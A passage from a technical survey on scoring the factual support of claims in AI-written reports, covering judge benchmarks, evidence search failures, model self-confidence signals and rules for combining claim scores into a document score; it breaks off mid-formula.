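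Jev and low-effort Astra are too close in accuracy to separate with this sample, but they make different errors. Jev approved 18 more of the 198 unsupported claims than Astra. The paper's disagreement counts imply that Astra rejected about 25 more of the 297 supported claims than Jev. Astra is safer if a missed error could hurt someone, while Jev wastes less of an editor's time on claims that are supported.

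At these prices, checking a 300-claim report costs about 1.4 cents with Jev and $2.68 with Astra, or roughly $27 if Astra judges each claim ten times. Do Rosario and Atef also tried keeping Jev's confident verdicts and sending only the other claims to Astra. This cost $2.92 per thousand claims and was about as accurate as using Astra for everything, but sending Astra the same share of claims chosen at random worked just as well. Jev's probabilities separated supported claims from unsupported ones better than they identified Jev's own mistakes.

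### Accuracy on a shared benchmark

The usual benchmark for these judges is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 collections of claims with human labels. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, from LLM-AggreFact, describes the task as judging whether evidence documents support a statement. The benchmark supplies the evidence, so it doesn't test the search for evidence. The mid-November 2026 standings come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), and the older results below come from Bergeron and colleagues. All figures are balanced accuracies, for which guessing scores 50%.

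| Judge | Average of 11 | News summaries (CNN) | RAGTruth | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore (up to three models) | 79.5% | 76.5% | 87.8% | 60.0% |
| nimble-v4-max (decision model) | 79.5% | 67.6% | 90.5% | 60.4% |
| Jev (decision model) | 78.7% | 67.2% | 87.0% | 59.9% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% | 65.5% | 84.0% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 68.1% | 84.3% | 59.6% |
| HalluGuard | 75.7% | 61.1% | 84.0% | 60.0% |

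Progress has been slow. The best systems are now less than four points ahead of GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024. Differences of about a point between the top systems mean little, because Hobbs and Hinson's 95% interval for GauntletScore, their own company's system, runs from 78.5% to 80.5%.

GauntletScore questions at least two models about each claim, starting from even odds that the claim is true. Each answer multiplies the odds by a limited factor, and a contradiction counts only if two models agree on it. Two answers that each triple the odds would take them from 1:1 to 9:1, a score of 0.9. Hobbs and Hinson found that the combination beat two of its three models, each tested alone, by 1.7 and 2.2 points. On a smaller sample, its lead over the third, a general-purpose frontier model, was only 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The clearest gain is on full-length news articles.

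The average also hides large differences between kinds of text. ExpertQA contains answers to questions experts wrote about their own fields, and every judge in the table scores about 60% on it. The labels may be unreliable, or judging the claims may require specialist knowledge. Either way, someone checking a technical report should expect accuracy closer to the ExpertQA score than to the average.

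Even the better figures leave many mistakes in a long document. When Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial decision models alone, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. Take a report with 300 claims, 15 of them unsupported. A judge with those rates would catch 10 of the 15 and wrongly flag about 31 of the other 285. The report would appear to be 14% unsupported when the true figure is 5%. HalluGuard shows the same problem on RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents. It flagged 2,380 claims, and 1,396 of those flags were false alarms. (The scores themselves still need calibrating.)

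### When the search misses the proof

A low score can mean that the claim is false, that the evidence doesn't cover it, or that the search missed the right passage. An editor should correct a claim that the evidence contradicts, but if there is no evidence for a claim, it makes more sense to search again first.

Search failures can distort the score of a whole document. Suppose every claim in a report is supported, the search finds the evidence for 90% of them, and the judge accepts 89% of the claims whose evidence was found. If the judge rejects all the others, it will accept about 80% of the claims, and a fully supported report will be scored as about 20% unsupported. About half of that error comes from the search, and a better judge wouldn't remove it.

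It therefore helps to keep "supported", "contradicted" and "not found" as separate outcomes instead of merging the last two as HalluGuard does. A checker can then repeat the search for the "not found" claims with different wording. If many of them turn out to have support, the original search was too weak for its scores to be reliable.

### Partial support and scattered evidence

Suppose a document includes the claim that Marie Curie won the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering radium and polonium, and the passage mentions the prize but not the reason. Neither "supported" nor "unsupported" fits, because the passage supports only part of the claim. A score of 0.5 from an ordinary judge would mean that the two labels are equally likely, not that half the claim has support.

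A judge with a middle label can make the distinction. If it returns probabilities for full, partial and no support, a simple graded score is

$$g=P(\text{full})+0.5\,P(\text{partial}).$$

A claim that is certainly half supported gets 0.5, but so does a claim that is equally likely to be fully supported or unsupported. The checker should therefore store the probabilities of full, partial and no support along with the score.

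Even claims that pass as supported can differ in how closely they follow the source. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, use a fictional company report that gives total revenue as $847.2 million. An answer can quote the figure, round it to "over $847 million", or call it "revenue", which assumes that the reader meant total revenue. An answer to "Is Acme doing well?" also has to choose what counts as doing well. All of these might pass as supported, but the last deserves more scrutiny. Sarkar and colleagues propose labels such as quotation, paraphrase and deduction. So far this is only a proposal, and they acknowledge that annotators would find it hard to apply too many labels consistently.

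Sometimes the evidence fully supports a claim, but no single passage does. Checking "Marie Curie won her second Nobel Prize eight years after her first" takes one passage that dates the first prize to 1903 and another that dates the second to 1911. If the checker scores the claim against each passage separately, both scores may be low, and so the maximum will be too. FENICE's runs of five sentences help only when the two facts are close together. If they are in different documents, the checker has to score the claim against the best few passages combined. Errors are more likely with longer text, so it makes sense to do this only for claims that score low against every single passage.

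### Tables and scanned pages

Most judges read plain text, so for scanned pages they rely on optical character recognition (OCR), software that turns an image into text and often garbles tables, stamps and handwriting. *AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of these errors in forms, letters, reports and other business documents. Its system gives a large model both the OCR text and the page image, and normally follows the image when the two disagree.

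In a controlled test of whether cited pages supported the claims attached to them, about a third of the 928 citations were correct. The test is also useful because it compares an entailment model, small verifiers and a system built on a large model. The last column is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Judge | Input | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected (calculated) |
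|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa entailment model | Text | 81.4% | 68% |
| MiniCheck | Text | 57.5% | 96% |
| AlignScore | Text | 33.0% | 98% |
| AtomCite with Gemini | Text and image | 90.4% | 95% |

AlignScore rejects two thirds of the correct citations, so it would often send an editor to check a page that is fine. This is partly because Qian and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 for all the text detectors, and a lower one would have suited AlignScore better. But the missing image also matters. AtomCite rejected 9 to 10% of supported claims, depending on the model behind it, and 21 to 30% when Qian and colleagues replaced the image with text from a better OCR program and changed nothing else. Preserving the page layout in the text and using more computation helped only a little.

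The gap looks even wider on citations that AI models had produced themselves, where the text-only version rejected 44 to 49% of supported claims and the full version rejected 5 to 12%. This comparison probably overstates the full version's advantage because of how the claims were selected. An automatic label had marked all these citations as wrong, and annotators mostly rechecked those that some checker had accepted. Of the 450 claims they found to be supported after all, AtomCite had accepted about 443 with at least one of its three models. The controlled test is more reliable, and it still shows a large gap.

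Qian and colleagues also count partial support as an error. AtomCite caught every claim with no support, and the only real errors it missed were partially supported claims. Splitting the claims further, checking each part separately and requiring every part to pass lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.8 points, because one mistaken verdict was enough to reject a supported claim.

### Confidence from the model itself

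Sometimes there is no evidence to check against, and the only available signal is how confident the model seems. One way to measure this is to have it answer the same question several times. For a claim $c$ and $m$ new answers $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the agreement score is

$$a(c)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[y_j \text{ supports } c].$$

If three of ten new biographies of Curie say that she shared the prize with Rutherford, the claim scores 0.3. Methods of this type, such as SelfCheckGPT and LUQ, are based on the idea that a model repeats what it has learned well but varies what it makes up. Semantic entropy, a related measure for short answers, groups the answers by meaning and calculates $-\sum_k q_k\ln q_k$, where $q_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. Seven answers of "Becquerel" and three of "Rutherford" give 0.61, and ten identical answers give 0.

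Another way is to have the model state its confidence. Models that haven't been trained to do this are bad at it. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama 3 8B to rate its confidence in its own sentences. The rank correlation between these ratings and the sentences' accuracy was only 0.11 to 0.18 on three sets of questions, while LUQ's agreement scores reached 0.57 to 0.64.

LoVeC trains the model to add a rating from 0 to 10 after each sentence. In one version, the main part of the reward for a sentence with accuracy $f$ and stated confidence $c$, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, depends on

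$$f\ln c+(1-f)\ln(1-c).$$

For a false sentence, a confidence of 0.9 scores −2.3, while 0.5 scores −0.7 and 0.1 scores −0.1, so the penalty is much larger for being confidently wrong than for being unsure. When the trained models rated fixed texts, the correlation rose to between 0.57 and 0.66, and LoVeC was 20 times faster than LUQ because it doesn't need repeated answers. The two signals also contain different information, and combining them raised the correlation by about another 0.05.

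*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) introduces CURE, which attaches a confidence score to each claim instead of each sentence. In one biography, the model gave a score of 0.3 to a date it couldn't confirm. Liu and Wang had to train accuracy and confidence in separate stages because, when they rewarded both at once, the model learned to be confident about nearly everything, with about 95% of its scores above 0.9.

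Even after separate training, CURE's AUROC was about 0.67 on three benchmarks. Given one correct claim and one incorrect claim, it would rate the incorrect one higher about a third of the time. On biographies, the original model's token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC (0.69 against 0.68). Stated confidence can help an editor decide what to check first, but it is too unreliable to use for approving claims.

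### Why repeated misconceptions escape

Agreement detects only mistakes that vary from one biography to the next. If Llama had learned from its training data that Curie shared the prize with Rutherford, all ten new biographies would repeat the mistake and the claim would score 1.0. An entailment model that compares the claim with passage A would still score it near 0.

Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts errors by whether the model repeats them and whether it gives their words a high probability:

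| Type of error | Same wrong answer each time? | High token probability? | Signals that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | Yes | Agreement, another model as judge |
| Entrenched | Yes | Yes | Another model as judge |
| Confabulation | No | No | All three |
| Knotted | Yes | No | Token probability, another model as judge |

The judge in this table relies on its own knowledge, without evidence. It can catch an entrenched error only if it hasn't learned the same misconception, so Chauhan recommends using a model from a different company. That model may still have learned the misconception, since companies train their models on much of the same web text.

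Chauhan tested 15 scoring methods on short questions. On general trivia, the best method of each type had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.84 for Llama 3 8B, but only 0.65 to 0.68 for GPT-4o. This fits the idea that more capable models make fewer random errors, so a larger share of their remaining errors are stable misconceptions. On questions with no answer, the models invented one 88 to 93% of the time, and nearly all the methods were close to chance. One method, which asks the model whether its own answer is true, had an AUROC of 0.33 for GPT-4o, much worse than chance.

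A repeated error defeats an agreement check by construction, but how often such errors occur is less certain. Chauhan classifies 62 to 72% of the responses to unanswerable questions as entrenched, but for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash the agreement measure counted only identical wording. It found no matches, and the cut-off then placed every response in the "same answer" group. Only the Llama result, 62%, is real evidence of repetition. Chauhan also tested the method only on short answers, whereas each claim in a long document could fall into a different row of the table.

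### When to use the model's own confidence

These signals are the only option when no suitable evidence exists or the checker can't reach it, for example because the facts are in private records. They are also useful when a system must warn the reader while still writing and has no time to search.

Someone who receives a finished report often doesn't know which model wrote it or what the prompt was. They would then have to resample with a different model, which measures that model's confidence instead of the original's. LoVeC can rate a fixed text sentence by sentence without new answers, but someone first has to train a model to do this.

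If the model wrote from a supplied source and the checker can see its internal calculations, another signal is the model's attention weights, which measure how much each generated word draws on each part of the input. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) add up the weights for each source sentence, take the largest total for each generated word, and combine these totals into a score for the generated sentence. In summaries of medical conversations and reports, the score had an AUROC of 0.77 for a model trained on medical data but only 0.59 for a general one. Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of the medical model's output raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%.

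If evidence exists but checking every claim is impractical, the evidence-based judge can start with the claims in which the model is least confident. The checker should also draw a random sample from the high-confidence claims, because the model's entrenched errors will be among those claims.

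## Combining claim scores into one document score

An aggregation rule turns the scores of a document's claims into one number. The choice of rule matters because two documents can tie under one rule and be far apart under another. Three invented documents with 20 claims each show this:

- Document A has twenty claims at 0.95.
- Document B has nineteen claims at 0.99 and one at 0.19.
- Document C has ten claims at 0.99 and ten at 0.10.

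Suppose for now that these scores are support probabilities, so that the evidence really does support about 95% of the claims scored 0.95, and that the claims are independent of one another. Let $p_i$ be the support probability of claim $i$, $n$ the number of claims and $p_{(k)}$ the $k$-th lowest probability in the document. The main rules then give:

| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
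| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_i$ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Minimum | $\min_i p_i$ | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_i p_i\right)^{1/n}$ | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Rank-weighted mean | $\sum_k \frac{p_{(k)}}{k} \Big/ \sum_k \frac{1}{k}$ | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Expected number of unsupported claims | $\sum_i (1-p_i)$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| Any-error probability | $1-\prod_i p_i$ | 0.64 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

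Higher is better in the first four rows, and lower is better in the last two. The mean doesn't distinguish A from B. The minimum separates them sharply but puts B close to C, even though C has nine times as many expected errors as B.

### The mean and the minimum

The mean estimates the share of the document's claims that the evidence supports, so one minus the mean estimates the unsupported fraction. Many evaluations turn each score into a yes-or-no verdict before averaging. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses the share of claims that VeriScore labels as supported. With a cut-off of 0.5, document A would score 100%, even though one of its claims is probably wrong. Averaging the probabilities instead includes each claim's small chance of being wrong.

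The mean's weakness is that a bad claim affects it less when there are more good claims. The claim at 0.19 lowers B's mean from 0.99 to 0.95, but in a 300-claim document it would lower the mean by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is too small to notice.

*Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested the mean against the minimum. Its entailment model, SENTLI, compares each sentence of a summary with each sentence of the source. The mean of the summary sentences' entailment scores, which the paper calls soft aggregation, was taken from an earlier checker called SummaC. Hard aggregation uses the lowest score, so a summary scores high only if every sentence has strong support.

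In one version, SENTLI rescores each summary sentence against the most supportive and most contradictory source sentences combined. Soft aggregation then averages $p_{ent}-p_{con}+0.5$ across the summary sentences. A sentence whose content the source never mentions scores about 0.5, while a clearly contradicted one can score as low as −0.5. This distinguishes unmentioned content from contradictions, but the result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so it isn't a probability.

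The second judgment with hard aggregation gave the best results, beating soft aggregation on four of six datasets, but the overall gain was only 0.2 points. The summaries averaged about 63 tokens, or only a few sentences, so their mean and minimum scores can't differ much. We therefore can't infer much from this experiment about a 300-claim report.

*FIZZ* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) uses the minimum score across claims instead of sentences. It replaces pronouns with names, splits a summary into short claims and scores each one against the source, adding neighbouring sentences when a claim lacks clear support. The lowest claim score becomes the score of the summary. The result is easy to explain because an editor can go straight to the claim responsible for it.

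It also means that one badly extracted claim can decide the result. For example, a language model split a sentence about a "mass" that had risen above sea level into claims that included "The mass is a noun". No news article would support that, so FIZZ first removes any claim that doesn't follow from the summary. Without this filter, its balanced accuracy on summaries of CNN articles fell from 72.6% to 64.7%. On XSum, a collection of very short BBC summaries, the filter made almost no difference (69.3% with it and 70.0% without).

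The filter can't help when a genuine claim gets a low score by mistake. In one faithful summary, "The tweet was about a rocket landing" scored only 0.33 against the source, which is enough to make the whole summary fail when the minimum is used. FIZZ's entailment model had passed the full sentence containing that claim. Yang and colleagues used the minimum in all their main experiments, so the results don't show whether the mean would have done better.

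Using the minimum claim score as the document score becomes less reliable as documents get longer. If a judge wrongly scores 2% of supported claims below 0.3, and its mistakes are independent, a fully supported document with 20 claims has a 33% chance of getting at least one such score. With 300 claims, the chance is 99.8%. The minimum for a long document may therefore reflect the judge's worst mistake more than the text itself.

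### Softer penalties for weak claims

The geometric mean multiplies the $n$ claim probabilities and takes the $n$-th root, so a long document doesn't score lower just for being long. Low values pull it down more than they pull down the ordinary mean, but in document B the difference is small (a geometric mean of 0.91 against an ordinary mean of 0.95).

The geometric mean's main weakness is that it is too sensitive to scores near zero. If B's weak claim scored 0.001 instead of 0.19, the geometric mean would be 0.70. At 0.0001 it would be 0.62, although no judge can tell a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.0001. A single score of 0 makes the whole result 0. Anyone using this rule should set a minimum claim score, such as 0.01.

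A rank-weighted mean sorts the claims from weakest to strongest and gives the weaker ones more weight. With the table's weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, B scores 0.77, well away from both A and C. That is probably closer to how an editor would see the three documents. But the weights are arbitrary, and the result no longer estimates anything a reader could count in the document.

### Comparing the rules on real answers

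Bouchard and colleagues compared all four rules in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The answers averaged 80 to 156 words, with 22 to 32 claims in four to six sentences.

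Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims and graded both claims and sentences against Wikipedia. A Gemini grader could have favoured Gemini's own answers, so the researchers had GPT-4o regrade a sample. The two graders agreed on 89 to 92% of claims and 82 to 85% of sentences, with no sign of favouritism.

The scores were based on agreement with ten new answers to each request, not on evidence. Another method turned each claim into a question, asked the model that question several times and measured how often the replies contradicted one another.

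The study also included graph-based scores, which Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, introduced. Their method draws a dot for every answer and every distinct claim, and a line between an answer and each claim it supports. The number of lines from a claim is then its ordinary agreement score. Closeness centrality also takes into account which answers contain the claim:

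$$C(v)=\frac{|V|-1}{\sum_{u} d(v,u)},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of dots and $d(v,u)$ is the number of steps from claim $v$ to dot $u$. (This version assumes that every dot is connected to every other.)

For example, four short biographies of Marie Curie all give her birthplace as Warsaw, and three also mention the 1903 prize. One of those three adds that her husband was Pierre, and the fourth biography adds that she knew Rutherford. The claims about Pierre and Rutherford each appear once, so both have an agreement score of 0.25. The claim about Pierre has the higher closeness score, 0.39 versus 0.35, because it appears alongside more claims that the other biographies share.

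Jiang and Ruan's team reported that closeness improved a standard measure of error detection by 6.8% on average over existing methods. Bouchard and colleagues found much less benefit from closeness. In all ten combinations of model and dataset, plain agreement was the best method or within 0.01 AUROC of the best, and it needed about a third as many comparisons.

They then averaged the scores for each answer and measured how well the averages correlated with factual accuracy. The table shows the lowest and highest Pearson correlations across the five models, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

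| Score averaged over the answer | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, agreement | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Claims, closeness | 0.57 to 0.74 | 0.14 to 0.52 |
| Claims, repeated questions | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.61 |
| Sentences, agreement | 0.25 to 0.50 | −0.06 to 0.19 |
| Whole answer, text similarity (BERTScore) | 0.54 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.21 |

The agreement method clearly worked better when it scored claims instead of sentences, since many sentences are only partly right. The method that worked best on biographies did poorly on science and geography, where asking repeated questions worked better. No aggregation rule can compensate for claim scores that carry so little information.

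A score can rank claims well but fail when averaged over a document. PageRank, another graph measure, had an AUROC of 0.73 for claims in Llama's biographies, but its average for each biography had a correlation of only 0.05 with the biography's accuracy. PageRank values add up to 1 across each graph, so the average probably depends more on the graph's size than on whether the claims are true. Before averaging a score, it is worth checking that a value such as 0.6 means the same thing in different documents.

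The ordinary mean was the best rule overall. The geometric and rank-weighted means beat it in about a fifth of the combinations of model and scoring method. Taking the minimum lowered the correlation by an average of 0.10 to 0.17.

### When one error is unacceptable

Those results support using the mean to estimate average accuracy, which is what the study measured. They don't settle which rule to use when a single error would be unacceptable. The five models got only 65 to 79% of their claims right, so nearly every answer with 20 or 30 claims contained a mistake. With so few error-free answers, the data could hardly have shown which rule best identifies them.

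Using agreement scores also put the minimum at a disadvantage. A true but obscure detail may appear in only one of eleven biographies and get a very low score, so the lowest score in an answer often belongs to an unusual fact instead of a false one. This problem matters less when the judge checks claims against evidence. Bouchard and colleagues note that the minimum may be preferable in high-risk applications.

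However, the minimum doesn't estimate the chance that a document contains an error. If document A had 300 claims at 0.95 instead of 20, its minimum would still be 0.95, but it would almost certainly contain an error. The any-error probability takes every claim into account:

$$P(K\geq 1)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_i.$$

The probability of at least one error is $1-0.95^{20}=0.64$ for A and $1-0.99^{19}\times 0.19=0.84$ for B. However, A is more likely to contain two or more errors (26% against 14%), so which document is better depends on whether the publisher can tolerate one error.

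The two documents also differ in how easy they are to fix. Checking B's weak claim, and correcting it if necessary, lowers the any-error probability from 0.84 to 0.17. Doing the same for one claim in A lowers it only from 0.64 to 0.62, because the risk is spread evenly across A's claims, so the scores don't help an editor choose which one to check.

The expected number of unsupported claims, $E[K]=\sum_i(1-p_i)$, is the same for both documents. It equals $n(1-\bar{p})$, where $n$ is the number of claims and $\bar{p}$ is their mean score, so it adds no information beyond the mean and the length. An editor planning repairs also needs the individual scores to see whether one claim or twenty need attention.

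Multiplying claim probabilities compounds small errors in them. Suppose the evidence supports 99% of the claims a judge scores, but the judge gives each one 0.97. The mean is off by only two percentage points, but the estimated probability that a 20-claim document contains at least one error is 46% instead of 18%. Schuster and colleagues warn against reading SENTLI's outputs as probabilities, especially on unfamiliar text. Raw scores like these can be used in a mean or minimum to rank documents, but multiplying them does not give a meaningful probability.

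A sensible document probability can also hide bad claim probabilities. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model to state its confidence in each claim when the only label is whether the whole response is correct. If a wrong response has ten claims at 0.8, their product is 0.11, which is suitably low for the response, so training on the product does little to correct the overconfident claims. If the document score is the minimum instead, at least one claim must fall to 0.11 to give the same result, which encourages the model to identify its weakest claim. The minimum may therefore be more useful in training even where the product is the right formula for the finished document.

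### When claims stand or fall together

The any-error formula assumes that errors in different claims are independent, which is rarely true in a real document. For example, if ten claims come from one misread table, they will probably all be wrong.

Dependence between claims can greatly change the any-error probability without changing any claim's own probability. The table shows four versions of document A. In each version, every claim has a support probability of 0.95, and the expected number of unsupported claims is 1.

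| How A's claims are related | Any-error probability | Average number of errors if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| One in ten such documents uses a poor source | 0.26 | 3.8 |
| Four groups of five, each all right or all wrong | 0.19 | 5.4 |
| All twenty stand or fall together | 0.05 | 20 |

The second row assumes that each claim has a 0.99 chance of being supported if the source is good and a 0.59 chance if it is poor. The probability of at least one error is then $0.9(1-0.99^{20})+0.1(1-0.59^{20})=0.26$. In the last row, 95% of the documents are perfect and every claim in the rest is wrong. The mean and the expected number of errors are the same in both rows, so they don't show how differently the errors are spread across documents.

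When nobody knows how the claims depend on one another, it is still possible to put limits on the answer:

$$1-\min_i p_i \;\leq\; P(K\geq 1)\;\leq\; \min\left(1,\sum_i(1-p_i)\right).$$

The lower limit holds because a document is at least as likely to contain an error as its weakest claim is to be wrong. The minimum rule therefore gives the smallest any-error probability consistent with the claim scores, which is one minus the minimum score. The upper limit applies when errors tend not to occur together, so that a document rarely has two.

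The limits run from 0.05 to 1 for document A, from 0.81 to 1 for B, and from 0.90 to 1 for C. Dependence matters most for documents like A, where every claim looks fairly safe, and hardly matters when one claim is very doubtful. Documents like A are also the ones a publisher is most likely to consider releasing unread.

Real errors do seem to cluster, based on figures from Bouchard and colleagues. In GPT-4o mini's biographies, 64.7% of claims were correct and each sentence had about 4.5 claims. If errors were independent, about 14% of sentences would be entirely correct, but 34.7% were. The other four models show a similar gap. This calculation is rough because sentences vary in length and some people are easier to write about than others. Good claim scores would already be lower for obscure people, so not all of this clustering would distort a calculation based on those scores.

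The judge's mistakes can cluster too. If a search tool can't open a particular journal, every claim that relies on that journal may get a low score, and multiplying those scores counts the same failure many times.

A practical response is to group claims that share a source, a table or a premise, estimate the probability that each group is free of errors, and multiply those probabilities instead of the ones for individual claims. This assumes that the groups are independent, which is more plausible than assuming that every claim is. If the grouping is uncertain, reporting the probability of at least one error in the document with and without grouping shows how much the grouping changes the estimate.

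### How one early error can make later claims wrong

Dependence also arises from the way language models write. A model produces text one token at a time, and everything it has already written becomes part of its input. After making a mistake, it may continue in a way that is consistent with the mistake.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) gives an example in which GPT-4 wrongly stated that 9,677 is not prime, then justified this by writing that 13 × 745 = 9,677 (the product is 9,685). When asked separately, GPT-4 correctly denied that 13 is a factor of 9,677, so it could recognise the second error but made it anyway to justify the first.

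The same thing can happen with terminology. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes a system that was asked about "BVI noise", the sound of a rotor blade hitting a vortex. It expanded the abbreviation as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", then discussed the wrong kind of sound source. The explanation was internally consistent, so a reader from outside the field might well have believed it.

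Suppose a model expands an abbreviation correctly 95% of the time, and five later claims depend on it. Each later claim has a 0.99 chance of being supported if the expansion is right and a 0.20 chance if it is wrong, so its overall chance is about 0.95. Multiplying the probabilities for all six claims as if they were independent gives a 26% chance of at least one error, but the true figure is $1-0.95\times0.99^5$, or about 10%. When the expansion is wrong, however, five of the six claims are wrong on average.

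*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states the general idea as an inequality. If the model made an error at step $t_0$, then at a later step $t$

$$P(\text{error at } t \mid \text{error at } t_0)\;\geq\; P(\text{error at } t)+\Delta(t-t_0),$$

where $\Delta$ is the increase that comes from continuing a text unlike those the model learned from. The inequality alone doesn't give the size of $\Delta$, which is what an estimator would need.

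In some texts, an early error seems to have very little effect on later claims. When Zhao and colleagues put false details in the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies, even the next sentence's accuracy fell by only 0.5%. A model can get Harrison Ford's birth date wrong and still list his films correctly, but in the prime-number example it can't give a correct justification for a wrong answer. Errors are likely to spread in arguments, calculations and explanations, and much less so in lists of separate facts.

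Research reports contain many arguments, and the AI agents that write them act on what they find, so one error can lead to others. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) links a later error in an agent's work to an earlier one when the later one appears to follow from it. For Google's and OpenAI's systems, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain occurred in the first third of the process. That figure probably overstates how harmful early errors are in themselves, since they have more later steps to affect. A link also shows only that one error could have led to another.

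An editor who knows which claims depend on which can correct the expansion of "BVI" first, then rewrite every claim that relies on it. If the checker records only six low scores, the editor may correct the claims one at a time without noticing their common cause.

### Weighting errors by severity

All the rules so far treat a wrong page number like a wrong drug dose. With a cost $w_i$ for getting claim $i$ wrong, the expected loss is

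$$E[L]=\sum_i w_i(1-p_i).$$

The expected loss, like the expected number of errors, doesn't depend on whether the claims are independent. Suppose documents A and B each contain one drug dose with a weight of 10, and every other claim has a weight of 1. A's expected loss is 1.45. B's is 8.29 if the dose is the claim scored 0.19, but only 1.09 if the dose is one of the claims scored 0.99.

Adding up losses isn't always appropriate. If one wrong dose makes a leaflet unusable, a second does little further harm. In that case it makes more sense to calculate the probability of at least one error among the claims where an error would be serious. A 300-claim report may contain only ten such claims.

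Choosing the weights is difficult. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2026) avoids numerical weights by dividing contradictions into major and minor. AI coding agents were given a short overview of each of 51 published papers, along with its figures, tables and references, and had to write the full paper. Wrong numbers, invented results and incorrect descriptions of the method counted as major, while overly strong generalisations and imprecise wording counted as minor.

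The final count included only major contradictions, which is the same as giving them a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. The agents averaged between 3.0 and 12.0 major contradictions per paper. The researchers checked 97 of the flagged claims by hand and found that 96% were genuine errors, but they didn't measure how many errors the system missed. Two levels are easier to apply consistently than a scale from 1 to 10, but with a weight of 0, even fifty minor errors don't change the score.

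Weights should also account for dependencies between claims. A harmless-looking definition may deserve a high weight if a later recommendation depends on it. Since any set of weights is partly a matter of judgment, it is sensible to calculate the loss with two or three plausible sets and see whether the ranking changes.

### Learning the rule from labelled documents

Instead of choosing a formula, a developer can fit one to documents that people have already checked. A simple version is logistic regression. If $r$ is the probability that a document contains a serious error, $m$ the mean claim score and $p_{min}$ the lowest, then

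$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r}=\beta_0+\beta_1 m+\beta_2 p_{min}+\beta_3\ln n.$$

Fitting chooses the values of $\beta$ whose predictions best match the labels. A rule like this can separate all three example documents because A and B have different minimums, and B and C have different means. It can also treat a low minimum as a weaker warning sign in a long document, and it works with raw scores as long as they behave the same way in new documents as in the labeled ones.

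Fitting a model to combine claim scores requires labelled data. At the pace of HalluHard's annotators, checking a hundred reports of 300 claims each would take about 2,500 hours. With so few documents, a model with many parameters would mostly learn their peculiarities, so most projects can justify at most about three or four inputs.

There is some indirect evidence that learning helps. Yang and colleagues' comparison includes the original SummaC and a trained version, SummaC-Conv. Training raised the average balanced accuracy across six sets of summaries from 62.8% to 69.7%. In a stricter test with a single cut-off for each set, the average gain was only 2.8 points, and the trained version was 3 points worse on CNN summaries. SummaC-Conv learns how to combine a sentence's scores against different parts of the source, then takes an ordinary mean over the sentences, so it is better evidence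 for training the claim scorer than for training the document rule.

### Rules for three-way verdicts

A checker that labels each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "no evidence" has to combine results twice. It first has to reach one verdict per claim, even if passages disagree. SENTLI takes the highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score from any passage. If neither exceeds 0.5, the verdict is neutral. Otherwise, the higher score determines the verdict. For example, SENTLI correctly labels the false claim that Marie Curie shared her 1903 prize with Ernest Rutherford "contradicted", because the list of winners contradicts it with a score of 0.85 and no passage supports it with a score above 0.03.

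The next step is to combine the claims. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, check sentences from AI-written research reports with this rule:

1. If the evidence contradicts any claim in the sentence, the sentence is contradictory.
2. Otherwise, if any claim is inconclusive, the sentence is inconclusive.
3. Otherwise, the sentence is supported.

This is the minimum rule again, with contradiction as the lowest value and support as the highest. It has the same weakness, since one mistaken verdict can decide the result. Huang and colleagues used the rule to turn the claim verdicts of older checkers into sentence verdicts, and VeriScore accepted only 37.0% of the supported sentences. They attribute such low rates to searches that fail to find the evidence, but the rule probably contributes. If each sentence has four claims and the mistakes are independent, a checker that accepts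 78% of supported claims will accept only 37% of supported sentences.

DeepFact doesn't apply the rule to whole reports, and it would be of little use there, because even a low rate of contradicted claims would make nearly every long report contradictory. Probabilities give a more informative result. Let $s_i$ be the probability that the evidence supports claim $i$ and $c_i$ the probability that it contradicts it. For independent claims,

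$$P(\text{supported})=\prod_i s_i,\qquad P(\text{contradictory})=1-\prod_i(1-c_i),$$

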